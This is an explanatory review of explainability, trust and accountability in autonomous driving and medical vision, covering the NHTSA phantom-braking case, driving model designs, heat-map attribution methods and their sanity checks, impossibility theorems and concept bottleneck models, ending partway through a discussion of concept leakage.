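# Explainability, Trust and Accountability in Safety-Critical Computer Vision and Autonomous Driving

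## What a driving vision system decides and what counts as explaining it

Researchers in explainable AI try to give people understandable reasons for what a machine-learning system did. This is hardest with deep neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These networks now interpret camera images in cars and read medical scans, where mistakes can injure people. Many researchers and officials therefore want the systems to be explainable. They expect that people will then trust them appropriately, that someone will answer for failures, and that engineers will build systems that are safer and harder to attack.

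A long-running complaint about Tesla cars illustrates what people want explained. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating "phantom braking". According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, the agency received 1,182 complaints about a population of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Typically a car at highway speed, with cruise control or Autopilot on, lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions.

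The document does not explain why the cars braked. According to it, some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move, in mid-2021, from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA then closed the case, citing a low hazard, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. A driver with one foot on the accelerator, a Tesla engineer and the regulator all had reason to ask why the cars braked, but a single explanation would not have met all their needs.

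### From camera image to manoeuvre

How much anyone can learn about a braking event depends first on the system's internal design. In the older, modular design, engineers build separate components. A perception module finds objects in the sensor data and draws a box around each, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, a planner chooses the car's path, and a control module turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the modules exchange boxes and trajectories, which makes the system easier to interpret and debug. An engineer with the log of a phantom-braking event could check whether perception had reported a vehicle that was not there. If it had not, the fault lay in a later module. But the detector is usually a neural network itself, so the log shows that it reported a car but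 not what in the image caused it to do so.

Modular systems also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues note that engineers tune a detector for detection accuracy and a planner for safety and comfort, so the system as a whole isn't tuned for a single goal, and errors compound from one module to the next. An end-to-end model avoids this by using one trainable program to turn raw sensor data into a path or a control command. Its parts pass each other learned features (long lists of numbers) instead of the boxes that a modular system would pass. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network named ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder.

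The most common way to train such a model is behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded drivers. For each recorded situation *s*, in which the expert took action *a*, the model π proposes an action π(*s*). Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(π(*s*), *a*), which measures how far the proposed action is from the expert's. The loss doesn't measure the reasons for an action, so a model can score well by exploiting a false correlation between something in the input and the expert's action. Chen and colleagues discuss this failure as "causal confusion". They also warn against treating "end-to-end" as a synonym for "black box", since a network can output bounding boxes or maps at intermediate stages and still be trained as a whole.

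A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, processes language as well as images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* can include camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". *F* is a large model that handles both images and language, and *H* is a smaller component, the action head, that converts the internal state of *F* into an action *a*. Some heads write the action as text, some calculate waypoints directly, some pick from a set of candidate paths, and some refine random noise into a path. Many driving VLAs also produce a reasoning trace, text about the scene and the decision, before or alongside the path. A single-system VLA does everything with one model, while in a dual-system VLA a slow language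 model guides a separate, faster planner that produces the path.

Hu and colleagues describe earlier end-to-end models as largely black boxes and VLAs as more interpretable. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise looks forward to "transparent, instruction-following, and socially compliant autonomous vehicles". This optimism needs checking, because outputting both a sentence and a path does not show that the path depended on the sentence.

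Self-driving companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as pursuing them. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, told Axios that it had tried such networks and found that, on their own, they fall short of its safety standard for a service of its size. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The companies' approaches may also differ less than these accounts suggest, since Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds Waymo's approach close to the way Tesla and Wayve describe theirs.

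Waymo's system mixes all three designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model that handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but it also outputs named objects and road features that other software can check.

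Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) includes the lesson "You can't build trust with a black box." Its remedy is a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer can block a dangerous path even if no one knows why the model proposed it.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, anywhere). At level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. At level 4 the car does all the driving within a limited area, and nobody on board needs to be able to drive.

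The phantom-braking Teslas were driver-assistance cars, so a driver who wondered why the car was braking could also override it with the accelerator. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such control. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) argues that information about what a car is doing matters for safety when the car may hand control back to a driver, but may serve mainly comfort and confidence at the highest level of automation. On that view, the safety case for explaining things to people on board weakens as automation improves, and the people who can still act on an explanation are mostly in engineering teams and public agencies.

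### What counts as an explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that someone presents intelligibly as the reason, or part of the reason, for an outcome. It can be text, speech or a picture. The definition does not require the information to be correct, so we also need to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A *faithful* explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output, while a *plausible* one sounds right to a person. "The car braked because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle" is a plausible explanation of phantom braking, given how many drivers mentioned shadows. Whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the network, which drivers' reports cannot establish.

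Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It differs from explainability, and the difference matters in practice because engineers can attach a fluent sentence generator to a network that nobody understands. The resulting system gives plenty of explanations but is barely interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) uses "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, as many writers do.

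That arrangement is a *post-hoc* explanation, one that engineers compute for a finished model they did not build to be interpretable. Engineers can instead build interpretability in, for instance by making the model decide only from a list of named objects that a person can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a post-hoc system in which one model chose actions in a game and another learned to imitate human players' explanations. Lipton warns that the system's explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". He adds that people's explanations of their own decisions may also be post-hoc.

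### Who asks, and what they need to learn

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into three groups: end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. They don't include judges or juries, although some crashes end up in court. The table applies the question of who needs an explanation to a car that brakes without visible cause.

| Who asks | What they need to learn | What they can do with the answer |
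|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether the car is still working properly and what it will do next | Stay in, ask for a stop, or not ride again |
| Safety driver (a trained person who monitors a test vehicle) | Whether the car is about to make a mistake, in time to prevent it | Take over |
| Engineer | Which component or learned association caused the braking, and where else it will recur | Change the data, the model or the code |
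| Crash investigator | What the sensors recorded, what the system detected and which path it chose | Establish the cause and recommend changes |
| Regulator | Whether the fault affects a whole fleet, and how dangerous it is | Seek a recall, or close the case |
| Court | Whether someone breached a duty and whether the breach caused the harm | Decide who pays |

A safety driver has perhaps a second or two to react and can use only a warning. An engineer has weeks, but a reassuring explanation is no use to her if it misdescribes how the system reached its decision. An investigator may have to work out the cause of a crash largely from the vehicle's own records. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", an International Telecommunication Union scenario in which a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses.

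### What explanations are supposed to achieve

In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (2021), Zablocki and colleagues reviewed camera-based driving models that learn by behaviour cloning. They wrote that "the need for explainability is strong in driving, a safety-critical application". The more specific benefits promised for explainability concern trust, accountability and secure design.

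Omeiza and colleagues report the view that meaningful explanations are "one way to build the necessary trust" in autonomous vehicle (AV) technology. Omeiza and Kunze go further in *Explainability*, a practical guide, calling explanations "key for building trust". Atakishiyev and colleagues call explainable driving systems "a viable promise for the trustworthy use of AVs". Much of this writing treats trust as a condition for public acceptance, which is a different goal from getting people to trust a car exactly as much as it deserves. The user studies that Omeiza and colleagues cite show that explanations can influence trust, but not whether they bring it closer to the level the car deserves.

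The accountability claim is that an explanation lets others work out who was at fault. Omeiza and colleagues expect a vehicle to provide an intelligible account "to facilitate the assignment of responsibilities". Atakishiyev and colleagues hope explanations will help when, after a crash, nobody can settle whether the human or the system was responsible, or it is unclear who must compensate the injured.

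Atakishiyev and colleagues say that engineers designing a system need informative explanations to debug it, and they propose explainability methods as a way to improve operational safety. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues argue that complex AI makes it harder to assure that a car is safe, and that explanation techniques can help. This claim depends most directly on faithfulness, because an engineer who repairs the wrong cause leaves the fault in place.

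### Why a good test score might not be enough

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an influential answer to the question of why anyone should need a car's reasons if it drives well. It also proposes three levels at which to evaluate explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm, as with an advertising server, or because people have studied and validated the system so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance, which is highly safety-critical.

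Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is *incomplete*, which they distinguish from uncertain. Engineers can quantify a tracking system's uncertainty about where a missile is and reason with it, but they cannot do so for a requirement that nobody managed to write down. Driving is incomplete in this sense because no one can list every scenario in which a car might fail, so no test covers them all. The objective may also be a proxy for the real goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control while ignoring whether patients will stick to the treatment. Similarly, a driving model that learns to stay close to recorded paths is optimising only a proxy for safe and lawful driving.

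Lipton recounts a medical case, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that shows the kind of problem inspecting a model can catch. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records could not have exposed the problem.

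Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness argument is persuasive about the gap, but they make a more modest claim for explanations as the remedy, calling them one of the ways to make the gap's effects visible. Their aircraft example also implies that enough study and validation could remove the need for explanations, so a carmaker could offer evidence from testing instead.

### Trust, trustworthiness, accountability and liability

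Lipton agrees that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match what they want, but he objects that researchers rarely define "interpretability" or "trust". If trust means confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Or it could mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which mistakes the model makes as well as how many. A driver loses little by handing control to a car that errs only where human drivers also err. But if the car brakes for no reason on an empty, sunlit road, where a person would not, a human supervisor is still useful.

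Lipton finds "interpretability" just as ambiguous. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood, and none of these guarantees the others. He asks researchers to define the term, state the purpose of an explanation and show evidence that it serves that purpose. Otherwise, he warns, they may optimise for "misleading but plausible explanations" that satisfy whoever asked.

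The driving literature sometimes confuses trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is how competent and dependable the system is. Under the heading "Trustworthiness", Atakishiyev and colleagues cite evidence that explanations increase users' trust. But an explanation can raise trust without changing anything about the car, and if the car is unreliable, the extra trust is dangerous. Omeiza and colleagues are more careful. They want *calibrated* trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, and they count excessive trust as a failure alongside distrust.

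Accountability also differs from legal liability. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to answer for what a system did and to bear the consequences, while liability, as Omeiza and colleagues define it, is a legal or financial responsibility. Atakishiyev and colleagues blur the two when they define accountability in driving as compliance with legal principles and cite as a milestone Mercedes-Benz's announcement that it would take legal responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving systems. A company can make that promise and pay every claim without explaining a single crash. Investigators may also reconstruct exactly why a car braked and still find no law that determines who should pay. Omeiza and colleagues write of calling the vehicle to account, but although the vehicle can supply a record, a person or company has to answer for what it did.

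## Heat maps that show which parts of the image mattered

If a car brakes on an empty road, an engineer might first ask which part of the camera image triggered the braking. One way to answer is with a heat map, a coloured overlay that shows a score for how much each pixel or region contributed to the network's output. Engineers usually compute heat maps post hoc, after the network has been trained. There are several formulas for doing so, and they can give different scores for the same image.

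### How the main methods compute a score

Write the image as a list of pixel values *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the network's score for some output, such as braking. The simplest heat map uses the input gradient, which for pixel *i* is

∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient for pixel *i* is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, the score can saturate. Once the score for a pedestrian is close to its maximum, small changes to the pedestrian's pixels barely move it, so those pixels get gradients near zero.

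Integrated gradients reduces this problem. The engineer picks a baseline image *b*, often an all-black one, and fades in the real image from there. Software averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. They depend heavily on the baseline, b. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is close to zero for any dark pixel, so a dark shadow on the road would score near zero even if it caused the car to brake.

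Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ a weight wₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all grid positions, and then computes

max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

at each position. Software stretches the result to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

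Occlusion doesn't need access to the network's internals. The engineer covers a region *r*, runs the network again and records the drop in the score, S(x) − S(x without r). The engineer also has to choose what to cover the region with, and the covering itself, such as a grey box, can affect the network's output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are regions or objects in the image. Let *v*(*T*) be the score when only the objects in the set *T* are visible. With *n* objects, object *i* receives

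φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum covers every set *T* that leaves out *i*. Equivalently, add the objects one at a time in every possible order, note how much the score rises when object *i* arrives, and take the average. Since *n* objects form 2ⁿ sets, software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Two pedestrians and one brake score

Suppose the brake score is 1 if either of two pedestrians is in view and 0 otherwise, and both are in view. Covering either one alone leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible, so occlusion assigns each an importance of 0. Yet they are the only reason the car is braking, and covering both would lower the score to 0.

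Shapley values give a different result. Adding the left-hand pedestrian to the image first raises the score from 0 to 1, while adding her second leaves it unchanged. Her Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.5, and the other pedestrian's is also 0.5.

The two gradient methods also disagree. Let *p* and *q* measure how visible each pedestrian is, from 0 to 1, and let the score be p + q − pq, which matches the rule when each pedestrian is either fully visible or absent. When both are fully visible, the gradient for *p* is 1 − q, or 0. Integrated gradients starts from an empty road and raises both visibilities together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradient for *p* is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the whole path.

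These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures what would happen if one pedestrian were absent, while Shapley values divide the credit for the score between the pedestrians. A court that wants to know whether the car would have braked without the left-hand pedestrian needs the occlusion result, but that result would mislead an engineer checking whether the network registered her at all. The Shapley value of 0.5 can also mislead, because it does not mean that removing her would halve the braking.

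### Early experiments on steering networks

An early test of whether heat maps could explain driving used NVIDIA's PilotNet, a nine-layer network that learned from human drivers to turn a front-camera image into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) built the heat maps from activations, the strength of each layer's response, instead of gradients. They averaged the feature maps in each layer, enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars. Where a road had no markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge.

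A strong activation doesn't necessarily affect the steering, so Bojarski and colleagues ran a counterfactual test. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted only those pixels sideways, then repeated the test with only the background and with the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as shifting everything, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than a map that looks sensible. But the test moved all the highlighted pixels together, so it can't show that any particular car or line mattered, and the widened regions covered more of the image than the map did. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later research version of the system that outputs a path for the car.

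In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built the heat map into the network. Their model divides the image into a grid of 200 locations and gives each an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before computing the steering. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On one dataset, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

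A large attention weight still doesn't guarantee that a region influenced the output. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand, which the network has to process before it can discount them. They therefore grouped the high-attention areas into blobs, blacked out each one in turn and measured whether the steering predictions got worse. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no demonstrated effect, and the researchers deleted these from the map as spurious. Some of them may still have mattered, because the test removes only one blob at a time. If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, blacking out one won't make the predictions worse, so both will look spurious.

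*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) also found ordinary attention unhelpful. Adding it to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced maps that the paper describes as "vague and verbose". *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) instead uses an extra training term to make a network produce sparse feature maps that each respond to a different part of the image. It reports that this was accompanied by fewer traffic infractions in the CARLA driving simulator. The extra term may have improved the driving for reasons unrelated to whether people can read the maps.

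### Scoring objects instead of pixels

A heat-map blob that covers three pedestrians doesn't show which of them mattered. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduces PixelSHAP, which gives each object a Shapley value. It is designed for vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. A program first finds and outlines the objects. PixelSHAP then hides different combinations of them, runs the model with the same question each time, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. This similarity is *v*(*T*) in the Shapley formula.

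How the software hides an object affects the scores. Blanking out the object's exact shape leaves a silhouette that the model may still recognise, while blanking out a rectangle may also cover nearby objects. Goldshmidt's method covers the rectangle but restores any other object inside it.

The driving version of the work, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), tested this on 250 street scenes. Annotators picked an object in each scene and wrote a question that required looking at it. With the compromise masking, PixelSHAP's top-scoring object matched the annotators' choice in 63.8% of cases for GPT-4o and 64.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 38.4% for choosing the largest object. With plain rectangles as masks, the GPT-4o figure fell to 55.7%. Results also got worse in scenes with more than 15 objects, which are common in city traffic.

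These percentages measure agreement with people, so they are evidence that the explanations are plausible. If a model relied on the wrong pedestrian to answer a question, a faithful method would identify that pedestrian and lose a point. The models in this test also only described traffic and did not choose a path.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving. They used an image generator to replace one object at a time with realistic background in 210 city scenes. They then measured how far, on average, each edit moved the model's predicted path.

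Some results are reassuring. Removing a traffic light moved the path by 0.48 metres on average, although traffic lights take up little of the image. Removing a person moved it by an average of 0.46 metres, and removing a car by 0.35. Where the colour of a light was identifiable, red lights had about three times the effect of green ones. Other results are odd. The most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket, and a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one stepping into the car's path.

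The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 draws its paths partly at random, so Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. Some of the odd rankings may therefore be sampling noise. Panda and colleagues also suggest that the model combines cues. For example, a person on the crossing and two red lights all mean "stop", so removing one changes little. This is the two-pedestrian problem in a real driving model. They conclude that the patterns by type of object are reliable but the scores of individual objects are not. Even the patterns come from unusual conditions, since the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image.

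### Maps that do not depend on what the network learned

A heat map can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the network's training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

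Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these methods had done well on other measures of quality.

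After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients maps, but the positive and negative scores were no longer related to the original ones. A person checking the map by eye could easily have accepted it.

Defenders of the failed methods blame the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data and the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, giving a visibly different map for a random network. That is a fair reason not to reject a method for one failure, but it does not show that any particular map of a road is accurate, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Passing is also weak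 evidence, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, the kind of network that finds cars and pedestrians in a modular driving system.

### A proof that some scores can be uninformative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a more basic limit applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one example, such as whether the predicted disease risk would change if the watermark on an X-ray were slightly different.

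Both methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an example and its average output over the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. If a model has a single input, completeness makes the score equal the output at *x* minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model only far from *x* can shift that average and give the score any value. The model's behaviour near *x* can also be reversed without changing the score, if the model is adjusted elsewhere to compensate. The score therefore does not guarantee anything about how the model behaves near *x*. Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs.

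The theorem states that, for any test based only on such scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin toss reaches the theorem's limit on the two, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than a guess. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of *x* and a sufficiently flexible family of models, such as ordinary neural networks.

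A worst case over all possible networks may be a poor guide to the networks engineers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might add helpful structure, so they trained ten networks on each of several datasets and compared each method's scores with the effects of changing individual features. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. On images, the simpler methods did too, including plain gradients. The experiment scored single pixels, while people usually read a heat map by region, but the theorem also covers groups of features.

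Unlike the other methods, plain gradients are guaranteed to show correctly whether the output is sensitive to a change in the input, if that change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model many times.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every feature) at once. The proof also has a version for the proof checker Lean. It starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If one trained model relies more on a car's brake lights and another more on the shrinking distance to it, no single ranking of the two cues is right for both. An engineer who retrains a driving network therefore can't assume that the old heat maps still apply.

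### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Radiologists can outline where a disease appears on a scan, which gives medicine a reference for checking heat maps that driving mostly lacks. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' outlines for ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located the disease best, but all seven methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Harvard Medical School reported the result under the title *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

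Some newer studies report better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 images had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. For the chest X-ray model *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and found that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. In 9%, they also saw signs that the model was responding to an image artefact. All 100 maps came from correctly classified scans, so the review doesn't show how the maps look when the model is wrong. The paper still describes Grad-CAM as only a coarse guide to location.

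A heat map may disagree with the radiologists because it misrepresents the network, or because it accurately shows that the network relied on something other than the disease. If a network relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, an accurate map would highlight the label and score badly. Saporta and colleagues' result is therefore a strong reason not to use heat maps to locate disease, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network. Separate experiments on people are needed to find out whether heat maps help doctors or engineers make better decisions.

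### What a heat map can still establish

Heat maps are most useful for choosing what to test. Suppose a map for one of the phantom-braking events highlights a shadow across the lane. The engineer can paint out the shadow, leave the rest of the image alone and run the network again. If the braking stops, and still stops when she fills the gap in several different ways, she has good evidence that the braking on that image depended on something in that region. This is true even if the heat-map method would fail every test above, because the evidence comes from the reruns.

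A negative result is harder to interpret. If the car still brakes without the shadow, the shadow may be irrelevant, or a second cue, such as glare from the road, may be enough by itself to trigger braking. An investigator would have to remove both to find out. Repeating the test over hundreds of recorded events could show whether shadows matter across the fleet, which is more useful to a regulator than a picture of one event.

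Even a successful test shows only which part of the image affected the network's output. One network might brake because it mistakes a shadow for a stopped vehicle, while another might brake because it mistakes the shadow for the edge of the road. Both could produce the same heat map and would stop braking if the shadow were removed, but an engineer would need to fix them differently.

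## Planners that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a network design meant to show what a system identified an object as, which a heat map cannot do. The network first scores a list of concepts that a person can name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and then makes its decision using only those scores. An engineer investigating phantom braking could then see from the scores whether the planner had reacted to a stopped vehicle or to something else.

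### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into one of these models. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match human labels for its concept. If *g* is the part of the network that turns an image *x* into concept scores, and *f* is the part that turns the scores into an output *y*, then

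y = f(g(x))

and the image has no other route to the output. Every training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but the finished model needs only the image.

Engineers can train the two parts in several ways. They can train *f* on the true concept labels, or on the scores that *g* actually produces. They can also train both parts together to minimise

task error + λ × concept error

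where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the network can distort its concepts in order to get more answers right.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-ray model scored ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then graded the severity of arthritis. Its typical error on the grading scale was 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. The bird model scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour, before choosing among 200 species. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%.

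People can also edit the scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and see whether the grade changes. Simulated corrections of this kind substantially improved accuracy. Each edit is also a counterfactual test that shows what the network would have predicted without the bone spur, though it can't show how the knee would have fared without one.

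Such tests work only if the network computes its output from the concept scores. Koh and colleagues contrast their design with a network that predicts concepts on a side branch, where editing a score does not affect the decision. A passenger looking at a dashboard of concepts could not tell which design the car used.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for building models this way comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to the common practice of training a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the second model matched the first exactly, the first would be unnecessary, but if it agrees only 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time and the user doesn't know when.

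An explanation can be unfaithful even when it closely agrees with a model's predictions. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, which would wrongly suggest that the software had scored defendants on their race. Rudin also shows that heat maps for different answers can look almost the same. In her example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky closely resembles the map for a flute.

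Many engineers accept these problems because they expect an interpretable model to be less accurate, a trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data.

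Her general explanation is that many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains one that people can understand. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable models are.

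Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities such as age and prior arrests, whereas a camera image is a grid of pixel values. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for vision. Her vision example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. This is encouraging, but recognising a sparrow is a much narrower task than driving through a city.

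Her argument about fidelity also concerns explanations that imitate a model, and it has less force against tests on the model itself, such as painting out a shadow and running the same network again. Still, a carmaker that says it needs a black box could reasonably be expected to try the alternative and publish the comparison.

### What happens when the list of concepts is too short

Concept bottlenecks can lose a lot of accuracy when their concepts don't cover the task. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with an ordinary network on three image datasets. On bird photographs, the bottlenecks identified species with 70–74% accuracy, and the ordinary network with 73%. PartImageNet has 158 object classes but labels for only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. Even a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy there.

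On PartImageNet, models with a *hard* bottleneck, which passes on a yes or no for each concept, reached 9–10%. Models with a *soft* bottleneck, which passes on finer-grained numbers such as 0.83, reached 71–75%, close to the ordinary network's 77%.

The soft models' success is suspicious. If the true concepts support only 12% accuracy, most of the soft models' accuracy must come from something else in the numbers. Researchers call this *concept leakage*: a score carries information that its name does not convey. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, leakage about the task occurs when

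I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true label for concept *i*, Ĉᵢ is the network's representation of it, and Y is the correct answer. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

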